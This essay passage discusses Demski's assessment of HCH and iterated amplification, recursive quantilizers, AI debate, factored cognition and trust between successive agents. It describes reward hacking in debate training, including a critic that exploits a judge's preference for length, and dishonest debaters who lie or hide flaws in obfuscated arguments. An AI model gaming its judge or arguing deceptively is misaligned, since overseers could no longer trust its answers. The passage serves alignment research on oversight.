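Demski ends the post unsure whether the analogy is "useful for anything", but he suggests two directions for research. One is a variant of iterated amplification that would approximate how BOI learns to use its oracle, instead of aiming at a single HCH fixed point. Such a system might try several ways of splitting questions and give more influence to those that did well.

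This proposal would need some way to tell which strategies did well. A logical inductor can use proofs for this, and estimates of building times can be checked when the building is finished. It is unclear what could provide such a check for a question like which of two laws is fairer. Since the proposal is for a system that someone would actually train, the warning about malicious strategies applies to it directly.

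The other direction is to look for assumptions about people that would guarantee trust. Demski's example is the assumption that human deliberation eventually notices and repairs any efficiently computable Dutch book against the HCH. With it, one might be able to prove something like the self-trust theorem for a process that combines HCH with learning. There is some hope of this because self-trust follows from the logical induction criterion alone. Garrabrant and colleagues describe that criterion as roughly a ban on Dutch books that an efficient algorithm can construct.

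Hugh would have to change over time for this to work, so the theorem would be about a succession of HCHs. The assumption is also very demanding. People notice and repair some of their inconsistencies, but Hugh would eventually have to repair every one that any efficient program could exploit, including those that depend on patterns he could never understand by himself.

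## How the assessment fits later views of amplification

### Selecting better question-answerers

Demski later proposed a system that could learn better ways of answering questions, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020). The system keeps the outline of iterated amplification but replaces the human who splits the questions with a selection process.

The selection uses a quantilizer, a cautious kind of optimiser. An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score, which is dangerous if the scores are slightly wrong. A quantilizer starts from a "safe distribution", a way of choosing at random that may give mediocre results but rarely leads to catastrophe. It then picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution. Suppose the safe distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c. At worst, every catastrophic option is in the top-scoring fraction, so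 the quantilizer's risk is at most c/q. If c is one in a million and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

In Demski's scheme, the options are whole question-answering systems. Besides answering ordinary questions, such a system can provide a way of scoring question-answering systems or a safe distribution over them. People supply the first scoring rule and the first safe distribution, and quantilizing with these gives a new distribution of systems. The next round draws two systems from that distribution and gets a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other. This continues until another round would change nothing, so the ideal is a fixed point, like HCH. In practice, a model would learn a faster approximation after each round, as in distillation.

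People would also give feedback on reasoning by examining systems and marking whole systems or single steps in their reasoning as good or bad. In the building example, they could mark down any estimate that makes no allowance for delays between the parts. The first round would eliminate systems that estimate this way, along with systems that fail to penalise others for doing so.

Demski wanted to allow "arbitrary improvements to the deliberation process". In IDA, a human decides at every stage how to use the system's abilities. Demski thought this might well make IDA safer but might also limit what it can do, because the results depend on how well humans split problems. Recursive quantilization also starts by imitating people, but people can point out faults in human reasoning, and the system then tries to do better. If they believed HCH was the right ideal, the system should end up approximating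 HCH.

Some readers asked whether all this could be given as advice to Hugh, the human in HCH. Demski thought it couldn't, because a safe HCH has to restrict what Hugh may do. For example, Hugh must not simulate an unrestricted search through a huge space of hypotheses, and nobody has yet written the full list of such rules. Hugh's copies also have to understand every step. A network trained on millions of X-rays may use a pattern that no doctor can describe. A safe HCH could not use that pattern, but recursive quantilization could if reasoning that people approve of supported it. Demski conceded that safety rules might exclude such patterns from recursive quantilization too, but argued that in that case no reliably safe method could use them. This is a good answer for skills that come from large amounts of data. It is weaker for methods that people can put into words, such as adding a margin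 for delays, because Hugh could follow those as advice.

Demski had also begun to doubt that quantilizers were the right tool. The limit c/q holds for one round. If every round weakened it by the same factor of 100, a risk of one in a million could become one in 10,000, then one in 100, and after three rounds the limit would rule out nothing. Later rounds might get so much better at recognising catastrophes that the added risks have a small sum, but Demski had no argument that they would. (A comment on the post suggests requiring each round to halve the risk. A risk of 0.1% in the first round would then add up to less than 0.2% over any number of rounds. But the estimates of risk would come from systems chosen earlier, so one bad estimate could spoil the rest.)

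Random choice causes trouble even in a single round. If only one system in a billion fits people's feedback well, q has to be about one in a billion to find it. Demski expected many more systems to have values that are just as coherent but wrong, and choosing one of those would be a catastrophe. In that case c is larger than q, so the limit of c/q on the probability of catastrophe is above 1 and rules nothing out.

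The scheme therefore implements only part of the learning variant of amplification that Demski had suggested in the comparison. It can change its methods, and it uses human judgments of reasoning where a logical inductor uses proofs. But it selects single systems, while a logical inductor's market combines many strategies that may each be good at something different. It also rebuilds its picture of good reasoning in every round, and Demski saw no guarantee against a Dutch book that exploits the changes between rounds. It offers a remedy for HCH's inability to learn but still gives no reason to trust the improvement.

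### Whether HCH deserves to be the standard

HCH has also served as a standard for debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. A proof that debate approximates HCH would be reassuring if HCH gives very good answers. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski is "personally uncertain" about HCH as a gold standard and about debate as a way to approximate it. He therefore looks for a defence of debate that doesn't depend on either idea.

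The defence assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge why it is bad, and that every misleading defeater has a defeater too. Demski's scoring gives a debater 1 point for an objection that seems decisive and takes away 2 if the opponent then defeats it. A debater therefore loses a point overall if the opponent exposes a false objection, and lying raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of exposure is below one half.

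Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that if debaters can always find another convincing lie, no scoring lets the judge tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. Demski conceded that the scoring helps only under odd assumptions that make debate look "pretty doomed overall". Demski still thought debate might prevent manipulation even if factored cognition fails, provided that every bad argument has a flaw that can be explained.

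Shah also separated two versions of factored cognition:

- The strong version holds that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the correct one.
- The weak version holds that, for any question with a correct answer, some tree of subquestions exists that a person can check. They can verify the answers at the bottom, and each higher answer on the assumption that those below it are right, and they never accept a wrong answer when the ones below are right.

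Suppose a conjecture follows from three lemmas. The weak version only requires Hugh to recognise this when somebody shows him the lemmas, while the strong version requires him to find them himself. According to Shah, HCH needs the strong version to be a gold standard, and IDA needs it because a human decomposes the questions during training. Debate needs only the weak version, but its debaters have to be capable enough to find the decomposition.

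An ideal HCH has enough copies of Hugh to search through every possible tree, which is one way to try to get from the weak version to the strong one. But Demski thought a safe HCH would have to forbid this kind of unrestricted search. Among so many arguments, some may persuade Hugh of something false.

Demski thought that even the weak version was false as stated. If Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, "fish" is the correct answer to the question of what he had for lunch that day, but no argument could establish it today. Shah agreed and explained that he had used "correct answer" to mean one that arguments can support.

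Strong factored cognition is a more exact form of the assumption behind Demski's remark that being the human in HCH is hard. Debate gives the difficult task of splitting the question well to systems that can improve with training. The human still has to judge well, which Demski also worried about. He imagined a judge who approves any travelling salesman's route that the AI describes as "democratic", without checking its length.

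### What delegation can supply

Other critics doubt that Hugh could manage his copies, and some compare HCH to a large bureaucracy. Suppose Hugh needs medical advice and can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud. He can ask a copy to choose, but neither that copy nor any copy it asks can tell them apart. Hugh may also put his question badly. If he asks how to make traffic faster when he wants people to get to work sooner, thousands of copies may solve the wrong problem.

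Defenders reply that a careful Hugh would not start by splitting the question. He could pass it unchanged to many teams, have them try different approaches and criticise each other, and devote over 99% of the work to finding mistakes. They add that the copies of Hugh, unlike the staff of a bureaucracy, all want the same thing.

The critics answer that Hugh has to think of all this and make it work. Watching the teams would not tell him what they had overlooked unless he already knew. This supports Demski's complaint, because HCH again has no outside signal that its methods are failing.

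Another doubt is whether HCH resembles one person thinking for a very long time, as Christiano's phrase "enlightened judgment" suggests. Someone who thinks for years can use each answer to ask a better question. As a crude model, suppose each answer increases the thinker's understanding by 10%. Ten answers would multiply it by 2.6, and a hundred by almost 14,000. Hugh gets excellent answers but has time for only a few. He also only reads the answers, without doing the practice that went into them, so he can't acquire a skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn.

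Defenders need only show that a large team without expertise can do what an expert does, even if the resemblance isn't exact. To choose a house, for example, some copies could rate every neighbourhood on criteria such as safety and price, while others combine the ratings. But this is an easy case, because Hugh already knows what matters to him in a house. Defenders also argue that many short-lived workers can share any knowledge that someone can state formally, and that intuition is only a faster way to reach the same conclusions.

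This objection concerns how much one tree can do, while Demski's is that nothing carries over from one tree to the next. But it also weakens the best reply to Demski, which is that HCH could learn while answering a single question. If Hugh can't match years of thought within one tree, he probably can't develop a much better method of reasoning there either.

In 2023, Christiano thought it unlikely that IDA or debate would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. But he saw little evidence yet of a practical obstacle for systems modestly beyond human ability, and he considered methods that split up tasks a core part of the AI labs' default approach to alignment. He also said that the safety case for a related plan at OpenAI depended on whether teams of weaker AI systems could compete with stronger ones, not on whether HCH was good.

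Amplification may also be valuable for reasons unrelated to HCH's quality as an ideal. *jsd's shortform* quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought that Christiano's proposal relied heavily on the insight that imitation can be very powerful without being equally dangerous. Demski likewise considers working from a person's behaviour to be one of HCH's advantages.

### Reasoning models and debate

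Since 2024, AI companies have built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a common form of training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. This resembles IDA, since in both a model works something out slowly and then learns to do it faster. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) compares the two. IDA relies on humans to split tasks safely, whereas there is evidence that reasoning models can learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve.

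People disagree about whether training reasoning models counts as amplification. Some suspect that companies turned to reinforcement learning because language models reasoned too poorly for repeated amplification to improve them much. Others reply that much of the recent progress comes from models learning to do quickly what once took long thought. On either view, reasoning models learn with the help of a program that checks their answers, which HCH lacks. This program plays the role that proofs play in a logical inductor, so a way of splitting problems can gain influence by succeeding. That fits Demski's suggestion for a learning variant of IDA, but it isn't evidence that HCH itself could learn.

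For many questions, no program can check the answer. Another model can act as judge, but the model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate helps. Shah co-wrote the paper, which lists iterated amplification as another approach to the problem of overseeing stronger systems. The team trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a fixed, weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to argue, as a critic, that a solution is wrong. The judge saw both sides, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost. The team kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure the results.

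Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability matters more because without correct answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

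In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time. A commenter on Demski's comparison had warned about this danger of trial and error. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the problem but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. The experiment also had one round of criticism instead of a tree of subquestions, so it provides little evidence about factored cognition.

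Debates that do split questions have a further weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent knows something is wrong but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) argues that this problem affects many recursive methods and presents a solution. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

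Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 subclaims and the estimator knows that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a probability of 99% and still reject the conclusion. The prover could object that the true subclaims deserve 100%, but those estimates are off by only one percentage point. The estimate for the false subclaim is off by 99 points, but pointing that out would refute the prover's own argument.

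An honest estimator can therefore beat a wrong argument. An honest prover can win with a correct argument only if it is also stable, meaning roughly that very small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The prover is a little like a trader in a logical-induction market, since both gain by finding a probability that is wrong in a known direction. But these rules cover a single debate, and any learning has to come from the training around it.

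*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also provides some evidence that splitting a task can lose its purpose. The paper names IDA and factored cognition among the methods that rely on decomposition. In one experiment, delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but nobody was left to consider whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A better way of splitting the task may exist. The weak version of factored cognition requires only that it exists, while the strong version requires the person delegating to find it.

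### Trust between a system and its successor

Kenton and colleagues think it is natural for developers to use each generation of models as the judge that trains the next. Some people also call this iterated amplification, although no human has to split up questions. They argue that an aligned model can keep a slightly stronger successor aligned, and that the successor can then do the same for the next model. This argument works only if each model has good reason to trust the next, and Demski found no such reason for the steps leading up to HCH.

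Demski's later work has focused on learning from feedback and on trust. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, from 2021, is about how people could correct every part of a system's reasoning. In a simple design, one layer contains hypotheses about the world and a second learns which of them to trust, but people cannot correct the second layer. If hypotheses can instead evaluate one another and themselves, the system's confidence in a hypothesis may depend on that hypothesis's evaluation of itself. Demski did not know how such a system should update its beliefs, but he hoped to extend logical induction to this kind of feedback.

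The work on trust starts from an agent that can modify itself or another agent. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski calls the original agent the predecessor and the modified one the successor. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both agents have it, no self-modification will change it. Demski considers self-trust the main obstacle to tiling results, since an agent that trusts its own future reasoning has less reason to tamper with it. This problem is a more general form of the question about HCH, because the agents need not be people or copies of one another.

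Two papers followed, *Understanding Trust* and *Communication & Trust*. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), the first treats self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. The second drops this assumption and allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own reasoning. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recounts that it grew out of Garrabrant's idea that letting instances of an agent communicate could strengthen the earlier theorems.

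The stated aim in *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, is to find out when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Demski asks there when one "boundedly rational learning-theoretic process" should come to trust another. The self-trust theorem answers a narrower version of this question, about a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices.
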